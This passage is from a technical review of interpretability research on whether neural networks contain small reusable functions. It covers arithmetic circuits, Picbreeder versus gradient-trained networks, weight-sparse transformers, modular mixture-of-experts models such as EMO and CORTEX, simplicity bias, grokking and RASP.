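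Carrying is a more direct test because it requires the columns to work together. Suppose a researcher runs the model on 347 + 231 and transplants the units neurons' activations from 347 + 235, so that the units add up to 12. The answer should be 582 if the units circuit passes a carry to the tens circuit, and 572 if the columns are independent. But the answer could also be 572 if the tens neurons work out the carry themselves from the original numbers. Baeumel and colleagues report that sums with carries use the same mechanisms, but they left such sums out of their main experiments, including those behind all the success rates above.

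Studies of training give the sceptics some support. In Pythia-6.9B, Nikankin and colleagues found that the rules accumulated gradually and that ablating them hurt accuracy at every stage they examined. They saw no sign of the switch to a different mechanism that occurs when small networks suddenly generalise on modular addition. *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, by Deng and colleagues, similarly concludes that models learning multiplication start with shortcuts that depend on few input tokens and later add patterns that depend on more, without ever learning the multiplication algorithm.

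Another good test would be to try numbers outside the familiar range, since an algorithm that works column by column should extend to longer numbers, while rules about particular ranges should not. Nikankin and colleagues caution that their conclusions might not hold for models that read numbers one digit at a time. Baeumel and colleagues did find digit circuits in one such model, Gemma 2 9B.

### The same picture from two different networks

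Arithmetic could be an unrepresentative example, but in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that the usual way of training networks has a more general problem. They call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network has several disconnected mechanisms for what should be one idea, such as separate ways of adding in calculus and in physics, so that little is reused. It is entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another, which would make them hard to separate. For example, changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the trees behind the person.

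The main evidence for this view comes from Picbreeder, a former website where visitors bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by taking each pixel's position and returning its colour. The site showed a visitor 15 pictures, the visitor chose favourites, and the site mutated or combined their networks to make the next 15. Nobody set a target image, but one line of descent produced a picture of a skull.

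Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network of the same shape, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull using gradient descent, the standard training method. After 100,000 steps, the two networks' pictures looked the same.

Since the networks' only inputs are pixel positions, each neuron's activations also form a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared early and later neurons built on it, with only 24 distinct patterns in the whole network. The trained network's patterns were a patchwork, and their left and right halves did not match until the final layer. When the researchers varied one weight at a time, some weights in the bred network changed the height of the mouth or made the skull wink, while those in the trained network only distorted the picture. Networks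 that drew a butterfly and an apple gave similar results, and one weight in the bred apple network swung the stem from side to side.

The trained network might be as orderly as the bred one when viewed along directions that combine several neurons, as the curve detectors were. Kumar and colleagues checked this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The patterns became slightly tidier but still looked nothing like those in the bred network. Varying the weights in random directions also produced distortions in the trained network and meaningful changes in the bred one. These results make a hidden order less likely, although both checks would miss one that a change of axes alone can't reveal.

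The experiment is convincing evidence that networks with identical behaviour can differ internally, but weaker evidence that training usually produces disorganised networks. The comparison covers three pictures and relies largely on visual judgement, and people had selected the bred networks over many generations because they liked the results. Each trained network also saw only one picture, which it could reproduce without learning that skulls in general are symmetric. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether training on many skulls would fix the problem. They also don't attribute the problem entirely to gradient descent. In earlier research, Picbreeder's own evolutionary method produced more bloated networks when given a fixed target, so the fixed target may matter more than the training method.

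Kumar and colleagues are more cautious about language models, saying it "remains possible" that their internals have the same flaw. One of their examples is GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. In three trials of each question, it correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things every time, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 every time. GPT-4 gets both right, but they point out that it might have one general way of adding or just separate ways that cover more cases. That is fair, but it means that good behaviour can never count against the hypothesis, so we can test it only by looking inside the model.

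### Symbols, words and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, ran a test of this kind on three Llama models. They wrote the same arithmetic problems as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on multiplication varied widely with the format, from 97 percent in code to 75 percent in symbols and 65 percent in words. If arithmetic is fractured, each format might have its own set of neurons, with some sets working better than others.

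The researchers ranked the neurons separately for each format and selected those that ranked highly in all three. For addition and subtraction, they kept the neurons shared by the top 100 to 500 in each layer and replaced the other later-layer neurons with averages. The model performed nearly as well as before, but it did much worse when they removed only the shared neurons. They then took problems that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. When the failed problem was in symbols, this corrected more than 97 percent of the mistakes in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. Copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

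This is good evidence against each format having a separate adder, but it doesn't fully establish reuse. The copied activations may already carry the answer by the later layers, so the transplant could work even if the two formats reached that answer in different ways.

The researchers therefore checked whether each shared neuron followed the same type of rule in all three formats. On average, only 30.6 percent matched exactly, ranging from 20.1 percent for multiplication to 53.9 percent for addition. Exact agreement is a strict standard because one neuron can follow several types of rule. The sets of types for any two formats overlapped by 75 percent on average. The formats clearly share neurons, but the evidence that those neurons do the same job in each format is weaker. In addition, the most common type of rule concerned the digits of the answer, which fits the account based on units,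 tens and hundreds.

Naganna and colleagues also say that removing arithmetic neurons in earlier research left many other abilities comparatively unharmed. This result, and the fact that three heads deliver the numbers and the operator, suggest that an engineer might be able to replace the whole collection with ordinary code, even if none of its parts is worth keeping. That would give the model a calculator but would not extract anything it had learned.

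### Testing whether a whole network comes apart

Most of these arguments concern one function at a time. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, ask whether an entire classifier can be divided into smaller parts that together behave like the original. They write the divided model as

F↓(x) = A(m₁(x), …, m_K(x))

where each part m scores a particular class or group of classes and A combines the scores into a decision.

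Earlier researchers had mostly judged such divisions by their accuracy on test data. Lee and colleagues consider this too weak. If a network and its divided version each get 50 out of 1,000 examples wrong, they have the same accuracy, but if the mistakes fall on different examples, the two disagree on 100. Their definition concentrates on inputs near the decision boundary, where a small change can alter the predicted class. A network is decompositional if someone can divide it so that:

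- the divided model disagrees with the original on no more than a small share, ε, of the inputs within a distance τ of the boundary;
- the overlap between any two parts stays below a limit, γ;
- each part is smaller than the original by a required margin, set by η.

Without the last two conditions, a copy of the whole network would count as one of its own parts. The researchers can't check every input near the boundary, so they search for inputs where the top two classes have nearly equal scores and use the disagreements they find to improve the division.

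Language classifiers mostly passed, but image classifiers, both transformers and older convolutional networks, often failed. This is surprising because the tidiest circuits in large networks were first found in image recognition. Lee and colleagues suggest that many visual tasks have intrinsic barriers to decomposition. Their experiments can't establish that on their own, because a better search might find a division that theirs missed. The language results also come from models that classify text, which is a much narrower task than writing it.

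It's also unclear how relevant either result is to extraction. The parts in this definition specialize in particular classes, whereas a curve detector is useful because many classes can share it. If a network relies on shared detectors, dividing it by class means either copying them into several parts, which increases the overlap, or leaving them out of some parts, which changes the decisions. An image classifier could therefore fail the test because it reuses its circuits heavily, and a language classifier could pass without having any reusable circuits.

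## The view that modules should be built in during training

Lee and colleagues tested classifiers that nobody had trained to separate into distinct parts, so it isn't very surprising that some of them didn't. Supporters of a third view would change the training. They think it matters little whether ordinary networks contain clean functions, because researchers can train a network under rules that keep its parts separate from the start.

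Researchers have tried rules that limit how many connections a network may have, which parts may work on the same text, or which examples may adjust which weights. The main test of each rule is whether the resulting parts are small functions that someone could describe, because a part can be easy to detach and still be as hard to understand as the network it came from.

### Setting most weights to zero

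An ordinary transformer is dense, meaning that nearly all its weights are nonzero, so each neuron is connected to every channel of the residual stream (a channel is one of the numbers in the vector at each position). Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code, allowing each neuron only a few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with a dense network and, over the first half of training, reduced the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

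They then pruned each model to find the smallest part that could do one task. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. They gave every node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream) a switch that, when off, froze the node's activation at its average over the training text. An optimiser searched for settings that kept both the error and the number of nodes switched on low. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent.

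The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well overall. When the researchers removed only the circuits, performance on the tasks collapsed, so the circuits passed a test of necessity as well as one of sufficiency.

### A circuit that closes a quotation mark

In one task the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model reads an opening bracket and quotation mark as one token, either `("` or `('`. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works as follows:

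1. In the first MLP, one neuron becomes positive at either opening token. A second neuron becomes positive at `("` and negative at `('`.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. Its query hardly varies, so the final position attends to the opening token whatever the string contains.
3. The head copies the value to the final position. A positive number raises the score for `")` and a negative one raises the score for `')`.

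For illustration, suppose the query's match score is 4 for the opening token and 0 for each of five other tokens. Attention turns scores into shares by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so the opening token gets e⁴/(e⁴ + 5), or about 92 percent. If the second neuron's value is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs +0.92 when the opening token is a double quote and −0.92 when it is a single quote.

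This circuit is readable enough that we can see where it might fail. Nothing in the three steps favours the most recent opening token. If an earlier line contained a string in the other style, the head would divide its attention between the two opening tokens, and their values would roughly cancel. The real model may avoid this somehow, since Gao and colleagues claim only that the mechanism holds on their test prompts.

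They did use another circuit to predict mistakes. This circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, which depends on how deeply the list is nested. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold, rather than keeping a count as a programmer would. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives in 10 tokens. The researchers therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, which suggests that they use a similar method.

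Researchers can read a circuit and still be unable to remove it cleanly. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only 9 of them, so removing the components would also cut the other 32. In the bracket circuit, the components have 283 connections, even after the researchers left out some that seemed redundant. The researchers also studied only three circuits by hand, which they picked because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day.

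### Whether the pruned circuits are the real ones

Pruning searches a very large number of possible subnetworks for one that gives the right answers, and it might find one that the full model never uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, tested this by training similar models on short stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, although on one of the three tasks the difference was slight and some sparse models' circuits were no smaller.

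Drori then made up a task that no model would be expected to learn, which was to follow a sentence about a man with "is" and a sentence about a woman with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95 percent accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes, so the circuit for the made-up task was only somewhat harder to find.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The prompts used for pruning always named one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by using the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender, and the full model got 81 percent of these same-gender sentences right. Drori pruned the model 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss.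 Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right word when the genders matched, so a module written from one of them would not reproduce what the network does.

The results do not directly test OpenAI's circuits, because Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the circuit for choosing a pronoun would have needed about 100 nodes. Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea.

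Researchers can examine a sparse model without pruning it. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) switched off one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule describing where in a text the weight mattered. They accepted a rule if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25 percent. On fresh text, the rules held reliably for 15 percent of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's model and 9.6 percent of those from a sparse model of Drori's, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense models.

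Sparse training helps by a factor of six or more, but around 85 to 90 percent of the surviving weights still have no short explanation. Even from a successful rule, we learn only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits built for this work perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. These faster circuits are inefficient for a matrix with a few nonzero weights scattered through it. Gao and colleagues expect some improvement but think this kind of network is unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

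With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but also made the predictions worse. Larger networks had smaller circuits and better predictions, but the researchers could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge.

Another option, which may take less compute, is to limit how many neurons are active at once and leave the weights alone. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small models on children's stories and let only the K most active neurons in each MLP pass on their output. In their main model, K was 8, out of 8,192 neurons. They tested whether another language model could use a short description of a neuron to tell which passages activated it. The other model was right 87 percent of the time for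 neurons in the sparse model and 61 percent for neurons in a dense model with the same loss. Guessing would give 50 percent. For 14 of 15 example predictions, circuits of at most 50 MLP neurons kept at least 95 percent of the probability that the full model gave to the right word.

Across 35 models, the loss roughly followed the formula

loss = 1.70 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons in each MLP divided by the length of the residual stream's vector, which was 256, so M is 32 in the main model. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 percent, and making the MLPs 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that interpretable models may not have to predict text less well. The comparison with an ordinary network is less flattering, since their main model needed eight times as many MLP neurons as the dense model it matched.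 The models also had only five layers, and nobody knows whether exponents this small would stay the same in a large one.

Sparse training looks less necessary if people can get similar units from networks that already exist. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that the computations of ordinary language models can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a trained weight matrix W as a product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. When they replaced single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters, their circuits usually needed fewer connections than those from rival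 methods. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model, also worked, but needed some retraining because small errors in each matrix add up.

Leo Gao answers the objection about cost differently. In a short note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he calls having to train new models a downside that his group accepts in order to get clean circuits. He and his colleagues would like to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3 and learn from them what to look for in dense models. They don't propose to replace commercial models with sparse ones.

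Gao and colleagues have also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change across, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. This evidence is early, but the bridges matter more for extraction than the rest of the project, because they would let people read a function in a network designed for reading and then find it in the network they use. Gao and colleagues admit that the project may not get that far, since capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

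### Experts chosen by document

Many large language models already consist of parts that run separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, in place of one large one. For each token, a router gives every expert a probability, and only the k experts with the highest probabilities run. This saves computation, but a reasonably long text uses most of the experts, so nobody can keep the "mathematics experts" and discard the rest.

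EMO, a model from Berkeley and the Allen Institute for AI, changes this with one extra rule. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, start from the observation that the tokens in one document usually concern the same subject. During training, the router first averages its probabilities over the whole document and selects the d experts with the highest averages as the document's pool:

pool = the top d experts by (1/T) · Σₜ pₜ

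where T is the number of tokens and pₜ contains the router's probabilities for token t. It then sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero, rescales the rest to add up to one, and picks the top k for each token as usual.

In a small example with two tokens, four experts, d = 2 and k = 1, the probabilities might be:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
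| Second token | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.25 | **0.30** | 0.125 | **0.325** |

An ordinary router would send the first token to expert 1 and the second to expert 4. In EMO the pool consists of experts 2 and 4, so the first token has to use expert 2. Over many documents, this pushes experts useful for the same subject to form groups. EMO doesn't need people to label the subjects, whereas FlexOlmo trains separate experts on domains that people define in advance.

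The real model has 128 experts in each layer, one of which always runs, and selects 8 of the others for each token. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained with a fixed d worked poorly with any other number of experts, so they drew d at random for each document. They also had to change a standard part of training that encourages routers to use all experts equally. Training software usually applies it to a few documents at a time, which spreads each document over many experts and works against the pool, so they applied it across a much larger batch.

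EMO and an ordinary mixture of experts with the same architecture, each trained on a trillion tokens, got these scores with all their experts available:

| Test | Ordinary | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

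Wang and colleagues say EMO matches the ordinary model, which is slightly generous, because EMO is behind on four of the five rows. It was behind on the same four when they trained both models on 130 billion tokens, so the rule probably does lower performance slightly.

EMO lost much less performance than the ordinary model when the researchers kept only the experts that the router preferred for a given subject. They could identify these experts from as little as one worked example. With a quarter of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point on the academic tests, while the ordinary model lost about 10. With an eighth, EMO lost about 3 points and the ordinary model about 15.

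These groups are separate parts in a useful sense, since people can run one without the others and need much less memory. But they are much larger and less specific than the small functions in the case for extraction. An eighth of EMO's experts still contains well over a billion weights, and "mathematics" is a subject rather than an operation with inputs and outputs that someone could specify. Wang and colleagues hope that modularity will eventually make components easier to interpret and debug, but they have only demonstrated a saving in memory. EMO's groups are easier to detach than the circuits found in models with sparse weights, but harder to read.

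### Whether experts are units of function

The experts in an ordinary mixture of experts may not be the right units to treat as modules, even though the architecture already separates them. Earlier studies disagreed about whether experts specialise in subjects or in superficial things such as punctuation. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, suggest that these studies disagreed because the specialisation is in the neurons inside the experts.

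They measured how much each neuron in six models contributed to the model's output on text about different subjects, and selected the top 6.25 percent of neurons for each subject. Sets selected using two samples of text on the same subject overlapped by 58 to 74 percent, compared with 15 to 24 percent for samples on different subjects and about 6 percent for sets chosen at random.

Part of the overlap within a subject could arise just because the router sends similar texts to the same experts. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated the overlap expected if the same number of neurons in each expert were selected at random. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so texts on the same subject tend to use particular neurons within an expert.

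Experts do still specialize to some degree. For a typical subject, 13 to 23 percent of the experts held a disproportionate share of the neurons specific to it, together containing 66 to 83 percent of them. The router also sent these experts more text on that subject. But the same experts contained neurons for other subjects too, so removing a whole expert to get rid of one ability would damage others. When the researchers shrank one of the models to 75 percent of its neurons, choosing individual neurons gave an average score 2.9 points higher than a method that removed whole experts.

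None of the six models was EMO, whose training might have produced cleaner boundaries.

### Sorting the parts of a dense model

*CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) sorts a dense model's weights into modules during training, without changing its architecture. It divides the weights into groups, each belonging to one attention head or one block of MLP neurons. There is one module for each domain of the training data, plus a shared module. Each group has a degree of membership in every module, and these degrees add up to one.

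The memberships depend on gradients, which give the direction and size of the change to the weights that each domain's examples call for. If all the domains call for similar changes, the group moves toward the shared module. If one domain calls for large changes that don't resemble the others', the group moves toward that domain's module. The memberships then control how much each domain may change the group. With some rearrangement, the update for a group is proportional to

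Σₖ (s₀ + sₖ) · πₖ · Gₖ

where s₀ is the group's membership in the shared module, sₖ its membership in domain k's module, πₖ the domain's share of the data and Gₖ its gradient. Suppose a group has memberships of 0.1 in the shared module, 0.8 in the code module and 0.1 in the law module. Examples of code then change it at 90 percent of full strength and legal texts at 20 percent.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on a model with 160 million parameters and on Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion. It gave the most exact answers in all six of their artificial domains, which included copying, reversing, adding and looking things up, and was competitive on real text. Forming modules did not hurt performance, at least in these experiments. The method needs a domain label for every training example, whereas EMO does not.

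It is less clear that CORTEX would give a reusable function its own module. One artificial domain is addition and another apparently combines addition with looking things up, so both might use the same adder. Suppose these two domains call for identical changes to a group, and the other four hardly affect it. A group's score for the shared module is the average similarity over all 15 pairs of domains, which is about 0.07 here because only one pair agrees. Its score for each of the two addition modules is that domain's share of the total gradient, 0.5, minus its average similarity to the other five domains, 0.2, or 0.3. These scores are higher than the shared module's, so the adder would be divided between the two addition modules.

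The same difficulty affects attempts to find modules after training. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) note that earlier researchers had found considerable overlap between the sets of neurons for different abilities. Their own method assigns every neuron to exactly one module, so its modules can't overlap even if the model's functions do. A neuron that helps with both algebra and accounting has to go in a single module. Rules like these can make the parts of a network easier to separate, but they discourage reuse unless they allow for functions that some tasks share and others don't need.

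## Why training would favour small shared functions

EMO and CORTEX sort a network's weights into groups because their designers added rules for that purpose. Ordinary training reduces the error, usually with a small penalty on large weights, and has no explicit rule about modules or sharing. If ordinary networks still contain small functions that several tasks use, something else must produce them.

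To explain why training would favour small shared functions, researchers have looked at the number of weight settings that give simple functions, the penalty on weights, the transformer's architecture, the structure of the training data, and limits on a network's size and connections. Some of these could explain why a network learns a simple function but not why two tasks would share it. For example, a network with a separate simple adder for every kind of sum would contain many simple functions but share none of them between tasks.

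### Simple functions take up more of the weight space

Every setting of a network's weights makes it compute some function, and many settings give the same one. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that simple functions get far more than their share of the settings. If someone picks the weights at random, the probability P(f) of getting the function f should satisfy, roughly,

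P(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

where K(f) is the complexity of f, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. Ideally K would be the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function's outputs. No procedure can compute that length in general, so researchers list the outputs and measure how far a compression algorithm can shrink the list. A long row of zeros shrinks to almost nothing, while a row of coin flips hardly shrinks at all.

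The bias has to be strong because complex functions are so numerous. About 2^K functions have complexity K, so there are about a billion times as many with complexity 40 as with complexity 10. A learner without this bias would nearly always learn a complex one. But if a is 1 and functions are about as probable as the bound allows, each function of complexity 40 is about a billion times less probable than each function of complexity 10. The two effects cancel, so the network is about as likely to compute a function of complexity 10 as one of complexity 40.

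For years it was hard to tell whether this bias or some other property of networks made them good at new examples, because nobody could change the bias much. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) weakened it in one type of network by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. They trained networks on functions of seven binary inputs. The networks learned the answers for 64 of the 128 possible input combinations, which left 2^64 ways to fill in the rest, or about 2 × 10^19.

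Networks with a strong bias towards simple functions and those with a weak one both fitted the training examples perfectly. When the target function was simple, the weakly biased networks made many more mistakes on the other 64 inputs, typically because they found a function more complex than the target. When the target was very complex, both kinds did badly. A learner that chose at random among all the functions that fitted the training examples did no better than chance. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the bias explains good generalisation only when the data also has a simple structure.

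Language models also seem to learn simple patterns first. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the need to study training, reviews evidence that a model's early predictions follow the frequency of each token. Soon afterwards they follow the frequencies of pairs of tokens, and then of triples.

The theory has gaps. The bound only sets an upper limit on a function's probability, so a simple function can still be improbable. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) notes that this happens in neural networks, so the simple functions a network favours may not be the ones that occur in nature. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) points out that the only rigorous proof covers true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when it is large enough. The bound also depends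 only weakly on the network, so it explains little about differences between architectures.

A more basic limit for extraction is that K(f) describes a function's outputs, not how a network computes them. The clock method, the pizza method and a complete table of answers all return the same results for modular addition, so they have the same K. Similarly, two networks produced the same Picbreeder skull, but only one was orderly inside. Simplicity bias may explain why a network correctly answers sums that weren't in its training data, but not why it would use a small circuit to do so.

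### The same answers from smaller weights

Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss in proportion to the sum of the squared weights, so if two circuits give the same answers, the one with smaller weights has the lower loss. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* uses this to explain why grokking networks memorise first and generalise later. A memorising circuit forms first because it is quicker to learn. A general circuit needs smaller weights to produce the same output scores, so weight decay gradually shifts the network from the memorising circuit to the general one.

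Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a network learns addition modulo 113, and the score for the right answer has to lead every wrong answer by 10 points. Memorising costs 0.02 units of squared weight per point for each training example, since every example needs its own storage. The general circuit costs 20 units per point, however many examples there are. With 3,000 examples, memorising costs 60 units per point. If weight decay multiplies the total by 0.001, the network can get its 10 points in these ways, among others:

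| Points from memorising | Points from general circuit | Squared weights | Penalty | Probability of right answer on a new sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 400 | 0.40 | 57% |
| 0 | 10 | 200 | 0.20 | 99.5% |

The last column assumes that the memorising circuit contributes nothing on new sums. On the training sums, the prediction error is about 0.005 in every row, so only the penalty changes. It falls all the way down the table, which gives gradient descent a path to follow even though performance on the training examples stays the same. (The cost is proportional to the points if each circuit has two layers of weights in a row. Making the weights in both layers √2 times larger doubles the output and also doubles the sum of squares.)

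With only 500 examples, memorising would take 100 units and the general circuit would still take 200, so the network should go on memorising. The crossover in this example is at 1,000 examples. The circuit-efficiency study tested for a crossover by further training networks that had already generalised, using a much smaller set of examples. Their accuracy on unseen sums fell again, as the theory predicts. This drop is better evidence for the theory than the original delay, which several theories can explain.

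Weight decay can't be the full explanation, because *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) reports delayed generalisation in a two-layer network trained without it. It is also unclear how far the competition between memorised examples and general algorithms applies to language models. Biderman and colleagues point out that these models are trained on most of their text about once, and that word-for-word memorisation usually takes substantial repetition. A general arithmetic circuit in a language model would therefore compete less with stored examples than with the partial rules that Nikankin and colleagues found. Weight decay would favour the general circuit only if it needed smaller weights than those rules did.

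### Functions that suit a transformer

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output on a general-purpose computer. A transformer can't run arbitrarily long loops, so some short programs are hard for it to implement. A more relevant measure is program length in RASP, a small programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. RASP's select operation chooses which earlier positions to read from, as an attention head's queries and keys do. Its aggregate operation averages the values at those positions, and its elementwise operations change each position separately, as an MLP does.

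Finding the most common token in a text takes two steps:

```
shares = aggregate(select(every position so far), tokens)
return the token with the largest share
```

For the string A B A, the shares are two thirds for A and one third for B. A string with 200 As and 100 Bs has the same shares, so the program works at any length. A program that compared the first, second and third tokens by position would handle A B A equally well but fail on longer strings.

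In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that if a short RASP program solves a task at every length, a transformer trained on short inputs should tend to handle longer ones too. The conjecture also requires the training examples to be varied enough to rule out an even shorter program that works only on them.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, searched small transformers for such programs. They often recovered a short one from models that worked on longer inputs, but recovered none from models that failed on them. This fits the conjecture, but the failures to recover a program are hard to interpret, because a model could contain one that the method can't recover. The method replaces the rescaling step in each layer with a fixed linear one, and Huang and colleagues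 found that this approximation tends to hold for the models that generalise. The models were also small, solved only formal problems, and encoded positions in a way that most modern language models no longer use.

A short RASP program makes a function easy to learn, but it doesn't directly affect how many tasks use the function. The architecture does affect reuse. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a head that copies a name in line 3 of a text can also copy one in line 300. But it applies each layer only once per pass. Suppose a model adds two numbers at a time and its adder is in layer 10. To work out 12 + 35 + 20 in a single pass, it needs a second adder in a later layer to add 20 to 47, where an ordinary program would call the same function twice. The model could avoid this by writing out 47 and reading it back as a token. Some duplication in a transformer may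 therefore come from its architecture, and no amount of pressure towards simplicity would remove it.

### One mechanism in many contexts

A more direct reason for tasks to share a function is that the training data contains the same procedures in different forms. A graph search works the same way in Python and in Java, so a network that learned it separately for each language would learn the same thing repeatedly.

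*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models separate what a program computes from the language it is written in. Each prompt described a task, then ended with the same formatting instruction. After a model had read the prompt, the researchers blocked its attention to the description, so it had to write the program using only the keys and values stored at the positions of the formatting instruction. Of 26 models, the strongest coders could still do this fairly often. The researchers chose the best three, two Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6-27B, and added the recurrent network RWKV-7 and, as a control, an old Pythia model with little training on code.

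They then edited the stored activations. To turn a request for the sum of a number's digits into a request for their product, they computed

edit = average over languages of [state(product, language) − state(sum, language)]

If the function and the language contribute separately to the state, the subtraction cancels the language. The averages left out the language of the prompt that would receive the edit, so a successful edit had to carry over from other languages. The researchers used such edits in three tests:

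1. In transport, the prompt asks for one function, such as the digit sum in Java, and the edit changes it to another. The new program should return 28 for the input 47, where the old one would return 11.
2. In installation, the prompt names Java but no function, and the edit supplies the function.
3. In composition, the prompt names neither. The researchers add one edit for the function and another for the language, and should get, for example, a digit product in Haskell.

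A program counted as a success only if its output passed six tests. Edits from other languages generally worked almost as well as edits from the same language, and functions and languages combined well. Adding a third choice, between loops and recursion, made composition much harder. The Pythia model showed no comparable effect.

Two further experiments make it less likely that the models had merely stored the text of the request. In the first, the researchers showed a model a single program in one language and transplanted the model's stored state into a prompt that asked for a different language. Among examples that the model could use from its stored state alone, at least 93 percent of the transplants produced a correct program in each of the four main models. In the second, Gemma-4-31B received a transplant from an example in the same language and wrote 32 correct programs out of 40,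 none identical to the example. When the model could see the example, it copied it word for word 39 times.

In the other experiment, the researchers trained models on nine Python examples of an invented function that counts the different digits in a number. The capable models could then write the function in several other languages, but the Pythia model learned it only in Python.

The separation was not perfect. When the researchers took the instruction to use a loop from Haskell prompts and added it to a Java prompt, Gemma wrote Haskell-like Java. All four functions in the main tests also worked through a number's digits, so they may have been fairly easy to change into one another. The descriptions used the same wording in every prompt, which Christensen and colleagues think probably raised the success rate. They had also picked models that store the task in a convenient place, and the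 same edits mostly failed on Mistral-Small-3.2, which may keep the information elsewhere.

These results also don't show that the model reuses a circuit. A model that writes a program to multiply digits doesn't multiply any digits itself. The languages share a representation of the request and later parts of the network that can act on it in Java or Haskell. That resembles a common interface, which would be useful to an engineer, but the edits don't show whether one circuit or many lie behind it.

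### An artificial set of languages

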